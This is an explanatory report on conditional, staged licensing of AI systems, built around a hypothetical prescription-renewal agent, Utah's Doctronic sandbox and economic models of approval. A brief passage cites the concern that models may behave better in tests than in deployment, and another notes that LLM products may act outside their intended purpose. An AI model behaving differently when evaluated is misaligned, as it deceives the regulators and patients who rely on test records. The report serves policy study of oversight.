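# Conditional staged approval of AI systems: licensing on progress toward safety criteria and verifying that progress

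## What it means to license an AI system on progress

Under a progress-based licence, a regulator permits limited use of an AI system because it appears to be moving toward a safety standard it does not yet meet. Regulators often face systems that look useful before anyone has shown that they are safe enough for general use. A regulator can refuse such a system until its developer (the organisation that builds it and applies for the licence) proves that it meets the standard, or admit it under tight limits, for a few hundred patients or on a few roads, while the developer improves it and collects the missing proof.

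The more familiar approach is to withhold approval until a product is shown to be safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, and in some versions may not even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats new drugs this way. The FDA gained this power after the S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, in 1937. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress made evidence of safety a condition of sale.

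Refusal has victims too, though they are harder to count. In the 1980s HIV patients' groups confronted regulators with people who could not wait for full proof. Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, generalised the complaint: if the number of new cases stays steady, each year of delay shuts one annual cohort of patients out of a promising treatment, whether the disease runs for months or for decades. American and European regulators already had routes for admitting a drug while some data were outstanding. Eichler and colleagues wanted to plan a drug's whole life that way. Under what they call adaptive licensing, the regulator approves a drug early for a limited population, then widens or narrows the licence after each further round of evidence. (An earlier name for the idea was "Progressive Licensing", according to *Enhancing translational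 research impact through collaborative process innovation*, which also traces a European pilot to it.)

They insisted that expected benefits outweigh expected risks from the first patient onward, though the regulator tolerates wider uncertainty around both estimates early on. This requirement carries over to AI, where limits on use do much to keep expected risks low. A mediocre system, for example, may do little harm while a physician checks everything it produces.

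For AI, the choice became pressing in 2026. In June the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, and by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under a framework the government had not released. The government had begun to influence which frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) developers may release and to whom. Leading developers had proposed tying further gains in capability to better safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harm). Both approaches require a way to tell whether safety is keeping up with capability.

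### The four parts of a progress-based licence

As a hypothetical example, a developer builds an AI agent that renews prescriptions. (The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with relatively little human intervention.) A patient who is running out of blood-pressure tablets asks the agent for more. The agent checks the patient's identity and last prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or hands the case to a physician. It never starts a new drug or changes a dose.

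The final criterion is the standard a system must meet for full approval. For the renewal agent, it is at most 1 harmful error in 10,000 renewals, shown with 95% confidence. This means that if the agent's true error rate were above 1 in 10,000, it would have no more than a 5% chance of passing. A thousand renewals without a harmful error would not be enough evidence, because an agent that makes 1 harmful error per 1,000 renewals, ten times the allowed rate, would still achieve that record about 37% of the time. A small trial therefore cannot determine whether the agent meets its final criterion, which is a large part of why a regulator might consider admitting it in steps.

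A milestone is an intermediate result that the developer must show before moving to the next step. It can use a different measure from the final criterion, and early on it nearly has to, because harmful errors are hopefully too rare to measure reliably. Utah, for example, has let several companies try out AI in clinical care. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI system that starts new treatments can apply for lighter review only after physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases. The system must also have caught every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that puts a patient outside the system's scope.

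A stage is a period of permitted use between milestones, with set limits on users, tasks, autonomy or volume. The renewal agent might begin with a physician checking every renewal before it goes out, and qualify for lighter checks later. Several proposals for clinical AI define stages mainly by the system's autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) sets out levels of "graduated authority" that widen only as evidence accumulates, and the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, attaches autonomy grades from L0 to L3 to its licences. Finishing a stage does not automatically open the next one. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) states that success in what it calls silent deployment, in which a system runs inside a clinic before anyone sees its recommendations, does not by itself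 justify showing those recommendations to clinicians.

The remaining part is a rule for what happens if progress stops. Without one, a system can stall halfway and become approved by default, because patients and pharmacies come to rely on it even though nobody decided that halfway was good enough. Utah's office has part of such a rule, under which a company that misses a benchmark does not advance and does not get a longer timeline. The rule also needs to cover the access a system already has. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed a licensing scheme in 2025 in which a board could put an AI system on probation, demand changes to the model, or suspend or revoke its licence, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the university. *Clinical Harness* adds that the triggers for such steps should be fixed beforehand. The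 rule should also set a deadline, since a system can stall for years without doing anything alarming enough to trigger a suspension.

### Approval with follow-up, sandboxes and gradual release

Many ordinary licences also impose follow-up duties, so these duties alone do not make a licence progress-based. *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases* describes the usual arrangement for drugs, in which the licence carries a presumption that the drug is safe and effective for its population, and surveillance and further studies start from that presumption. The holder of an ordinary licence keeps it unless someone finds a problem, whereas the holder of a progress-based licence stays at its current stage, or loses access, unless it provides proof of progress.

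Some schemes combine the two. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that an AI system that practises medicine should first score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. According to Penn LDI, the system would then see patients in a clinic while human clinicians review its cases, as a resident physician does, and only afterwards receive a time-limited licence for a defined set of tasks. They use "licence" only for the last step, but the supervised period is effectively a stage of approval too, because somebody has to permit the system to see patients.

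The nearest real counterpart to the renewal agent operates in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. Doctronic, an American company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

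This looks much like a progress-based licence, but it lacks a final criterion. It has stages and benchmarks to pass, although the signed text names the benchmarks (the rate at which physicians agree with the system, for instance) without giving numbers. The state can end it at any time and for any reason. Utah's office says it makes such agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating, and the agreement disclaims any endorsement or approval of Doctronic's technology. When the state medical board asked for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce, in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), called each agreement a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules. Even a flawless year in the sandbox can earn only an extension, and the old rule applies again when the relief runs out. The renewal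 agent's developer, by contrast, knows from the start what record would win it full approval.

Developers also release systems in stages voluntarily. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which the developer publishes research papers, then offers access through an interface it controls, and finally releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A careful company may move through these stages more slowly than any regulator would require, but it decides for itself what counts as understanding the system well enough to proceed, and it can skip a stage when a competitor does. A rule about stopping also can't work after the last stage, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

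### Why testing has to reveal how a learned system behaves

The renewal agent is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by its makers. An older kind of program looks up drug interactions in a table, and a pharmacist can read the table and notice that a row is missing. Training the agent produces an enormous quantity of numbers, and none of them is an entry for a patient on blood thinners who has just started taking ibuprofen. People find out what the agent will do with such a patient by testing it on cases like that.

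Before a system operates, safety engineers usually list everything that could go wrong to support the claim that it is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a complete list is infeasible for AI, because new capabilities and risks are discovered only after testing that resembles deployment. Examinations do not make up for an incomplete list. Bressman (2026) points out in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that generative models can excel at test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or vary unpredictably in real settings.

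He concludes that developers must measure these risks before deployment, so that nobody discovers them through harm, which is a reason not to admit systems early. But the most informative tests are the ones closest to real use. A stage in which physicians check every renewal before it goes out is a compromise, since the patients are real but a physician can catch errors. Even then, the problems found depend on who is testing. About three months into the Utah pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

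"Progress" also means something different for an AI system than for a drug. For a drug, progress under adaptive licensing means learning more about a molecule that stays the same. An AI system can itself improve while people are still learning about it, and each improvement makes the existing evidence a little less relevant.

An update also reaches every copy of the renewal agent at once if they all run the same model. A physician who picks up a bad habit harms only her own patients, and a colleague may notice, but an update that leaves the agent slightly too ready to accept what patients report about their kidneys affects every copy. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of a related danger in the Utah pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she is concerned that once customers have adopted an AI tool, its vendor may be able to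 change it significantly without the scrutiny that the first version received.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The physicians worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare noted in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has since begun an independent review. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response. That may well be good for patients who would otherwise wait for a physician, but the 91% agreement rate applies only to the system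 before any such tuning.

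## Deciding whether progress is a sound basis for access

Before defining any stages, a regulator has to decide whether to admit an unproven system. Early access shortens the wait for people who would benefit, and it lets the regulator learn things that prior testing can't show. For example, testers can try the renewal agent on thousands of invented patients, but they can only guess how real patients will describe their side effects, or how many will hide one because they want their tablets.

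Regulators of company mergers have the same difficulty. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it had to guess whether Facebook would combine the two services, and doubted that this would be easy. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) recounts that Facebook later integrated them anyway, which the Commission could find out only by allowing the merger.

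The WhatsApp case also shows that an activity may be hard to undo by the time its effects are visible, and Facebook was making a break-up harder still by tying the two platforms together. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, raise a similar concern that secondary schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. People in the first stage also bear the risk of an unproven system, largely for the benefit of those who come later. Unlike patients, who can consent to that risk, pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless car on trial have not agreed to it.

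### A worked example

Suppose that a system is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3. Releasing it fully is worth +100 if it is good and −300 if it is bad, in whatever unit the regulator uses to compare benefits and harms. Refusing it is worth 0. Releasing it at once is therefore worth

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = 70 − 90 = −20.

If full release and refusal are the only options, the regulator should refuse, even though the system is probably good.

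Now suppose the regulator can first allow 5% of the exposure (the amount of use in which harm could occur), and benefits and harms grow in proportion to exposure. This first stage is worth 5% of −20, or −1. A test then fails 80% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. A system that proceeds to full release gets the remaining 95% of the exposure, worth +95 if the system is good and −285 if it is bad. The total depends on whether the regulator stops systems that fail the test.

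| Case | First stage | Good systems afterwards | Bad systems afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator always acts on a failed test | −1 | 0.7 × 0.90 × 95 = 59.85 | 0.3 × 0.20 × (−285) = −17.10 | about +42 |
| Regulator acts half the time | −1 | 0.7 × 0.95 × 95 = 63.18 | 0.3 × 0.60 × (−285) = −51.30 | about +11 |
| Regulator never acts | −1 | 0.7 × 95 = 66.50 | 0.3 × (−285) = −85.50 | −20 |
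| Regulator always acts, but a bad system does its full damage in the first stage | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−300) = −86.50 | 59.85 | 0 | about −27 |

If the regulator acts on every failed test, a system that wasn't worth releasing becomes well worth admitting. Most of that gain comes from its willingness to stop systems. Stopping bad systems saves 0.3 × 0.8 × 285 = 68.4 and stopping good ones loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 95 = 6.65, a net gain of 61.75. If the regulator acts on a failed test with probability p, the licence is worth −20 + 61.75p, which reaches zero at p = 20 / 61.75, or about 32%. A regulator that expects to act less often than that should refuse the system at the start.

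Acting half the time is a plausible assumption. Of 46 cancer uses that the FDA conditionally approved between 2013 and 2017, 22% ended in withdrawal and 20% won final approval without statistically significant evidence of benefit, according to figures in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025).

In the last row of the table, resolve doesn't help. All the damage happens before the test detects anything, and the test still rejects a tenth of the good systems, so the result is worse than releasing everything at once.

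The example also shows when a first stage is unnecessary. If the developer could run an equally accurate test in a laboratory, with no real users, the value would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 300 = +45. That is about 3 more than the best staged result, though a long enough delay in the laboratory would cancel the gain. Real use is worth its risks mainly when it provides evidence or benefits that the regulator can't get more safely.

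### What economic models add

Withdrawal is free in the example but costly in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model. In the model, a regulator decides whether to allow an activity whose effect on society becomes public only after a firm undertakes it. The regulator can then order the firm to undo the activity at a cost. Even if the activity looks harmful on average, the regulator should allow it unless the cost of undoing it exceeds a certain threshold.

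In the worked example, the test fails 31% of all systems, so a staged licence worth 41.75 before withdrawal costs breaks even when each withdrawal costs 41.75 / 0.31, or about 135. Each withdrawal could therefore cost more than the whole benefit of a good system, which is 100, before the licence stopped being worthwhile. But the developer can raise this cost, for example by persuading pharmacies to drop their old renewal process, and then point out how disruptive a withdrawal would be. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that the threat of a later reversal can deter firms from proposing worthwhile activities.

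#### How quickly to widen access

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the new technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will come.

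They find that adoption should be gradual and typically slow at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, its average arrival time is 20 years if it is coming at all, and half of the sectors that have adopted would be stuck. Under these assumptions, 20 quiet years only reduce the chance of a disaster from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. It seems odd that a better technology should arrive later. But faster improvement also raises the damage from a disaster, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay costs relatively little. (The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces.)

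This gives less support to progress-based licensing than it may seem to. In the model, people learn just as much about the danger over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Early adopters go first because they have less to lose, and others learn nothing from their experience. The model therefore supports starting with low-damage uses, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether a trial is worth its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experimentation to future work.

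In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and learns both from scaling and from waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to go ahead, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains. Nobody can scale the technology back down. In this model, an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on scale that the regulator moves as it learns more, gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm may be learning privately. It is also the only policy with this property that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

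A stage with a fixed number of patients is close to such a cap. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), suggests why the cap should be hard. It compares a fixed limit on development with softer instruments, such as a tax that rises with the amount of research. Under the softer instruments, each period without a disaster can leave the developer just confident enough to continue, even though the regulator would have stopped at that level of confidence. The resulting losses have no upper bound. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that the limit should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, not when the developer grows more confident after a year without a disaster.

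#### How to keep the developer testing

A regulator usually depends on the developer for evidence, and the developer can give up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a developer that pays for research whose results everyone can see. The regulator approves the product once confidence in it reaches an upper standard, and the developer quits once confidence falls to a lower one. Approval is irreversible. Because the regulator doesn't pay for the research, it tends to demand so much that the developer quits too soon. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard. When research is costly enough, society does best in the model if the developer decides when to stop testing and ask for approval, though this result counts the developer's gains as part of the social benefit.

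*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) models a regulator that can change the approval standard as results come in. The regulator can commit to a rule and sees every result, but can't pay the developer. The best rule starts with a fixed approval threshold. If the results become so poor that the developer is about to quit, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep it testing, down to a point where the regulator lets it quit. Products that take longer to test are then more likely to be approved by mistake. If the developer also knows something about its product that the regulator doesn't, the best rule may include a fast track. A confident developer gets a low threshold at first, but if its results fall too far, the threshold jumps up. A developer that has exaggerated its confidence is more likely to face this jump, which discourages exaggeration.

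The fast track resembles a progress-based licence, since disappointing results bring tougher terms. Lowering the threshold because results are bad is much harder to defend when the threshold is a safety standard. A regulator could instead keep the final criterion fixed and use early access as the incentive. Xu and colleagues compare these two incentives for drugs. In one of their calibrated cases, a drug is worth $187 million to society if the regulator uses neither, $231 million if it only relaxes the final standard, and $270 million if it grants conditional approval, whether or not it also relaxes the standard. They assume that the regulator learns almost nothing from use outside trials, so the gain from conditional approval comes from benefits to patients and from sales that make the remaining trials worth paying for.

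Early access can therefore be worthwhile even when it provides little evidence, but a company that already earns money at an intermediate stage may be in no hurry to run a test that could end its sales. Xu and colleagues note that some drug companies with conditional approval blamed their unfinished trials on trouble recruiting patients, and that this was often a convenient excuse.

Henry and Ottaviani's model treats approval as final, so it is a poor guide to a licence that the regulator can withdraw. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) add withdrawal and continued learning after release. They favour lenient standards when a good product would greatly benefit people other than its developer, because the developer would otherwise test too little. When the developer keeps most of the benefit, they favour full-strength standards, with liability for harm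 to discourage excessive experimentation. An AI company that expects large profits from its system therefore has a weak case for leniency on these grounds.

### Objections to drug-style approval for frontier AI

All of these models assume a regulator that can identify the product and interpret the results. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that regulators can yet do this for frontier AI. A drug regulator examines a specific molecule, knows many of the places to look for harm, such as the liver, and can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same drug.

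The developer or a customer of an AI model can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or build it into a larger system, and either step may change its risks. It isn't clear when a changed model becomes a new product that needs a new approval. Staged approval makes this problem worse because it gives the model more time to change. The regulator can reduce the problem by licensing one version of a system for one task. This is practical for prescription renewals, but much less practical for a general-purpose model whose customers keep finding new uses for it.

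Carpenter and Ezell also argue that regulators may be unable to assign probabilities to the harms of AI, or even to imagine all of them. Staging helps regulators estimate the more ordinary risks. A few thousand supervised renewals, for example, will give at least a rough idea of how often the renewal agent overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs. But a stage without incidents reveals little about harms that are very rare or that nobody thought to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare the situation with the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that training may encourage advanced models to behave better in tests than in deployment, in which case a good record might be misleading.

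Staging does the least to limit risks that spread. A limit of 250 patients restricts how many people a bad renewal can hurt, but not the harm from a model that helps one of its 250 users make a contagious pathogen, a case that belongs in the last row of the table. Some of the danger also comes before any licensed use. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone can steal the weights of a model that its developer never released. A regulator worried about theft has to impose security requirements during development, because limits on release come too late.

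Staging would improve enforcement, which Carpenter and Ezell also have doubts about. Drug companies often neglect the studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that, for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. Under a progress-based licence, a developer that doesn't finish a promised study can't move to the next stage. This gives the regulator no power over developers who never apply, including those in other countries, although the regulator may be able to detect some of them because frontier training requires enormous computing power.

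Carpenter and Ezell don't think any of this proves that approval can't work. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they expect AI regulators to learn from experience too. But they warn that the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. Learning from experience is therefore a poor way to deal with those harms, even if the first step is small.

### A checklist for suitability

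The example, the models and the objections suggest five questions for a regulator that is considering a progress-based licence:

- Do the limits of the stage also limit the harm that a bad system can do?
- Will serious harm become visible before the decision on the next stage?
- Can the regulator end the system's use, and can people go back to what they did before at a tolerable cost?
- Does good performance at the milestones predict that the system will meet the final criterion?
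- Will the regulator really withdraw access if the system fails?

If the limits don't contain the harm, the regulator should refuse early access, whatever the other answers are. The other weaknesses are matters of degree, and the regulator can sometimes fix them. In the worked example, the licence would still be worth about +16 if the test caught only half of the bad systems, and its value would fall to zero if the test caught about 31% of them.

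The prescription agent does fairly well. Each wrong renewal mainly endangers one patient, so a cap on patients limits the total harm, provided that it covers all copies of the agent combined. Many errors would show up quickly, because a physician checks each renewal or because the patient soon feels ill. Slow kidney damage might not, so the regulator would have to make the stage long enough to detect it or order blood tests during it. Switching the agent off is easy as long as physicians can take over its cases. The regulator should therefore require the developer to keep enough physicians available and check that pharmacies haven't become dependent on the agent.

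It is less certain whether the milestones predict safety. An agent could agree with physicians 95% of the time and still make its worst mistakes in the remaining 5%, or in cases where the physicians are wrong too. Withdrawing access will also become harder as the number of satisfied patients grows. A regulator that doubts its own resolve can make each stage expire automatically, so that access ends if the regulator does nothing. With these precautions, the renewal agent is a reasonable candidate for a progress-based licence.

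Published model weights meet almost none of these conditions. Anyone can copy them, so capping downloads at a thousand does not limit use. People can run them on their own machines, where neither the developer nor the regulator sees what happens. They can also fine-tune the model, and earlier test results may not apply to the modified version. If serious harm comes to light, nobody can recall the copies.

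A developer could still be allowed to publish a model's weights, but the regulator has to judge publication against the full standard, because progress toward the standard is of little use when publication can't be undone. Any stages of access have to come earlier, while the developer still runs the model on its own computers and can cut users off. Even a long and successful period of such access only shows how the model behaves with the developer's safeguards in place. Before publication, testers would also need to fine-tune the model and try to remove those safeguards, since some people who download it certainly will.

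## Writing the stages, criteria and terms of the licence

A regulator that admits an unproven system has to word the terms carefully, so that it and the developer can later apply them without arguing over what they meant. Doctronic's agreement with Utah, as signed in October 2025, scheduled lighter physician review after the first 250 patients. But the system may renew about 190 different drugs, so 250 renewals would be an average of fewer than two per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before physicians can review that group less closely.

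### What the licence covers

A regulator could license a company to offer whatever it builds, or license only a single version of a single model. Utah's agreements fall in between, each covering one named company, one described product and one set of tasks. Doctronic's signed agreement refers throughout to the company's "artificial intelligence technology" without tying the permission to a version, and the attached proposal includes a promise to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. If the system changes with retraining, after a year the state could have only a little evidence about each of a dozen slightly different versions.

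The licence would need to cover more than the model's weights, because the same weights can behave differently in a different setting. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes licensing a deployment, defined by six things: the model, its data, the actions open to it, the human role, the technical controls and the intended use. For the renewal agent, these would include the pharmacy records it consults, its power to send a renewal, the physician who checks it, the off switch and the list of drugs. If the developer dropped the intake question about pregnancy, the agent would become more dangerous even though its weights stayed the same. Saparning also wants the licence to be a signed digital certificate that has an expiry date and that other organisations' computers can check. A pharmacy's software could then reject renewals from an agent whose licence had lapsed.

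The licence should also list the safeguards. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, which worked with seven AI medical products between April 2025 and March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), products built on large language models may begin to act outside their intended purpose if they have no active guardrails. A patient might ask the renewal agent whether to take two tablets instead of one, and the model may well answer. Forbidding dose changes in the licence does little unless the licensed configuration also includes a filter that stops such answers.

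China's conditional approvals for self-driving cars are narrow in most of these respects. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved two car models for trials of self-driving under set conditions. One, made by Changan, may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Designated companies operate the cars, and private buyers can't yet use the feature. Permission this narrow requires a new decision for every city and every increase in speed. This is a real drawback, but early on the regulator wants to make those decisions one at a time anyway.

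### What each stage limits

A stage can limit the number of users, the volume of use, the domain, the system's autonomy or the amount of work done without human review. For the renewal agent, a cap on renewals is better than a cap on patients. Many older patients take several drugs, and one of Doctronic's chief executives told Fierce Healthcare that people often come straight back for a second or third prescription. A cap of 250 patients could therefore allow many more than 250 renewals, each of which could be wrong.

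A licence limited to a domain where mistakes are mild can require fewer reviewed cases. In October 2026 Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah for eight topical medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 patients weekly afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Utah's agreement with another company, August AI, which handles refills. That agreement admits only stable adults on maintenance medicines and includes screening for suicidality. The weakness of a narrow domain is that the state can learn very little from acne creams about the safety of AI prescriptions for blood thinners.

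California limits the autonomy of driverless cars in stages, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Each permit also restricts the cars to conditions the company has specified, such as particular roads and speeds. Under draft rules the department published in 2025, a company would have to complete at least 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before applying for the next permit. A company can hold more than one permit at once, so it can test new software with drivers aboard while an older version carries passengers without them. The renewal agent's developer could similarly have physicians check every renewal from a new version while the established version runs under lighter review.

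#### Human review as a limit that weakens

Human review of every decision before it takes effect can weaken during a stage, even though it looks like the strongest limit available. The MHRA warns against treating human oversight as a fixed safety control. Users tend to examine a system's output less closely as it proves accurate and they get used to it. A physician who has approved 400 correct renewals in a row may not read the 401st carefully, so the protection could be at its weakest late in the stage, when the developer is about to ask for more freedom.

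Utah's terms for systems that start new treatments require two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. This is expensive, and it helps less if both physicians read the same AI-written summary. A cheaper method is to add renewals with known errors to the queue and report how many the physicians catch. The licence could suspend the stage if the catch rate falls below a set level. It could also cap how many cases a physician may review per hour.

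According to TechTarget, the physicians in Doctronic's pilot used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient didn't mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, even an attentive physician could make the same wrong decision as the AI.

Officials considered three responses to this problem in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). They could require Doctronic to retrieve each patient's existing health record or else hold a free video appointment, require it only to recommend these steps and record why patients decline, or change nothing. They chose the second option. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, by one estimate, and a strict requirement might exclude the people the service could help most. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense emergency refills from a record of past prescriptions.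 The officials also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, and that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one anyway.

The last argument applies only during phase one. The one about the drug list is also weak, because the same memorandum proposes that patients on certain listed drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban and the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone, should have recent laboratory results on file. A licence meant to produce evidence could also let patients without records use the agent, while the developer obtains full records for a random subset of those who have them and asks physicians to judge these cases again. The regulator would then learn how often the agent and its reviewer miss something that the record would have revealed.

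### Gates and tiers for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, two proposals define the stages differently. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador proposes that the largest AI projects need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with continued monitoring afterwards. The first approval addresses dangers that arise before any release, such as theft of the weights. But the model doesn't exist yet at that stage, so the regulator can examine only the developer's plans and security, and perhaps results from smaller models. Salvador says the main difficulties include specifying what makes a model ready for deployment and designing experiments that can test this reliably.

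Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone may use the first, which is intended for learning. The second, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use the third, for frontier AI. A regulating body assigns a system to a tier based on its capability, autonomy, intended domain, declared use and safety record. If these point to different tiers, the strictest applies. If the developer hasn't yet demonstrated safety, the body either grants the narrowest access within the tier or provisionally assigns the system to the next tier up until the developer provides the evidence.

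This default gives the developer a reason to produce the evidence, since access stays restricted until it does. Under Utah's similar rule for groups of medicines, a group with too few cases stays under full review. But a system already in the top tier can't be moved to a stricter one. For that case, Toh and Jain rely on a separate capability limit, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. A gate seems more suitable for models close to that limit, since even narrow access may be too risky, but for a modest model with some missing paperwork it would deny people a useful tool for little gain in safety. A provisional tier, like any other stage, would also need a deadline.

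### The final criterion and the milestones

The regulator can fix its criteria before use begins or settle them as it learns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an elaborate procedure for fixing them early. Under its older procedure, a utility got a construction permit, built a reactor and only then obtained an operating licence, so a dispute about safety could hold up a finished plant. Under a combined licence, the commission authorises construction and conditional operation together. The licence includes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). The company reports each item as it completes it and may not load fuel until the commission finds that the plant meets all the criteria. The Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences for two new reactors in February 2012. The list for the first, Unit 3, had 398 items, and the commission found in August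 2022 that the reactor met all the criteria.

The analogy between a learned system and a reactor has limits. The nuclear tests take place before the reactor has fuel, so a failure exposes nobody to radiation and costs the owner only time and money, whereas the renewal agent is already serving patients when it fails a test. The nuclear tests also largely check that the builders followed an approved design. A trained model can't be checked against a blueprint in this way, so its criteria have to describe behaviour. AI regulators can still copy the practice of writing down each test, its method and its pass mark before anyone sees a result. This prevents the developer from picking the most flattering measure afterwards and the regulator from adding a requirement because it has grown nervous.

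When a use is new, there is a case for waiting to set the criteria, because a number chosen at the start may turn out to be absurd. A sensible compromise would be to fix the final criterion at the outset and set each milestone before its stage begins. The regulator could then use what it learned in stage 1 to set the stage 2 milestone, but it couldn't move the stage 1 milestone after seeing the stage 1 results.

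#### Whose disagreement counts

A later Utah agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, includes numerical pass marks, which the Doctronic agreement lacks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

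Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed the first of these tests. However, when the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The rate is therefore 91% or 97% depending on the counting rule, so the licence has to state the rule.

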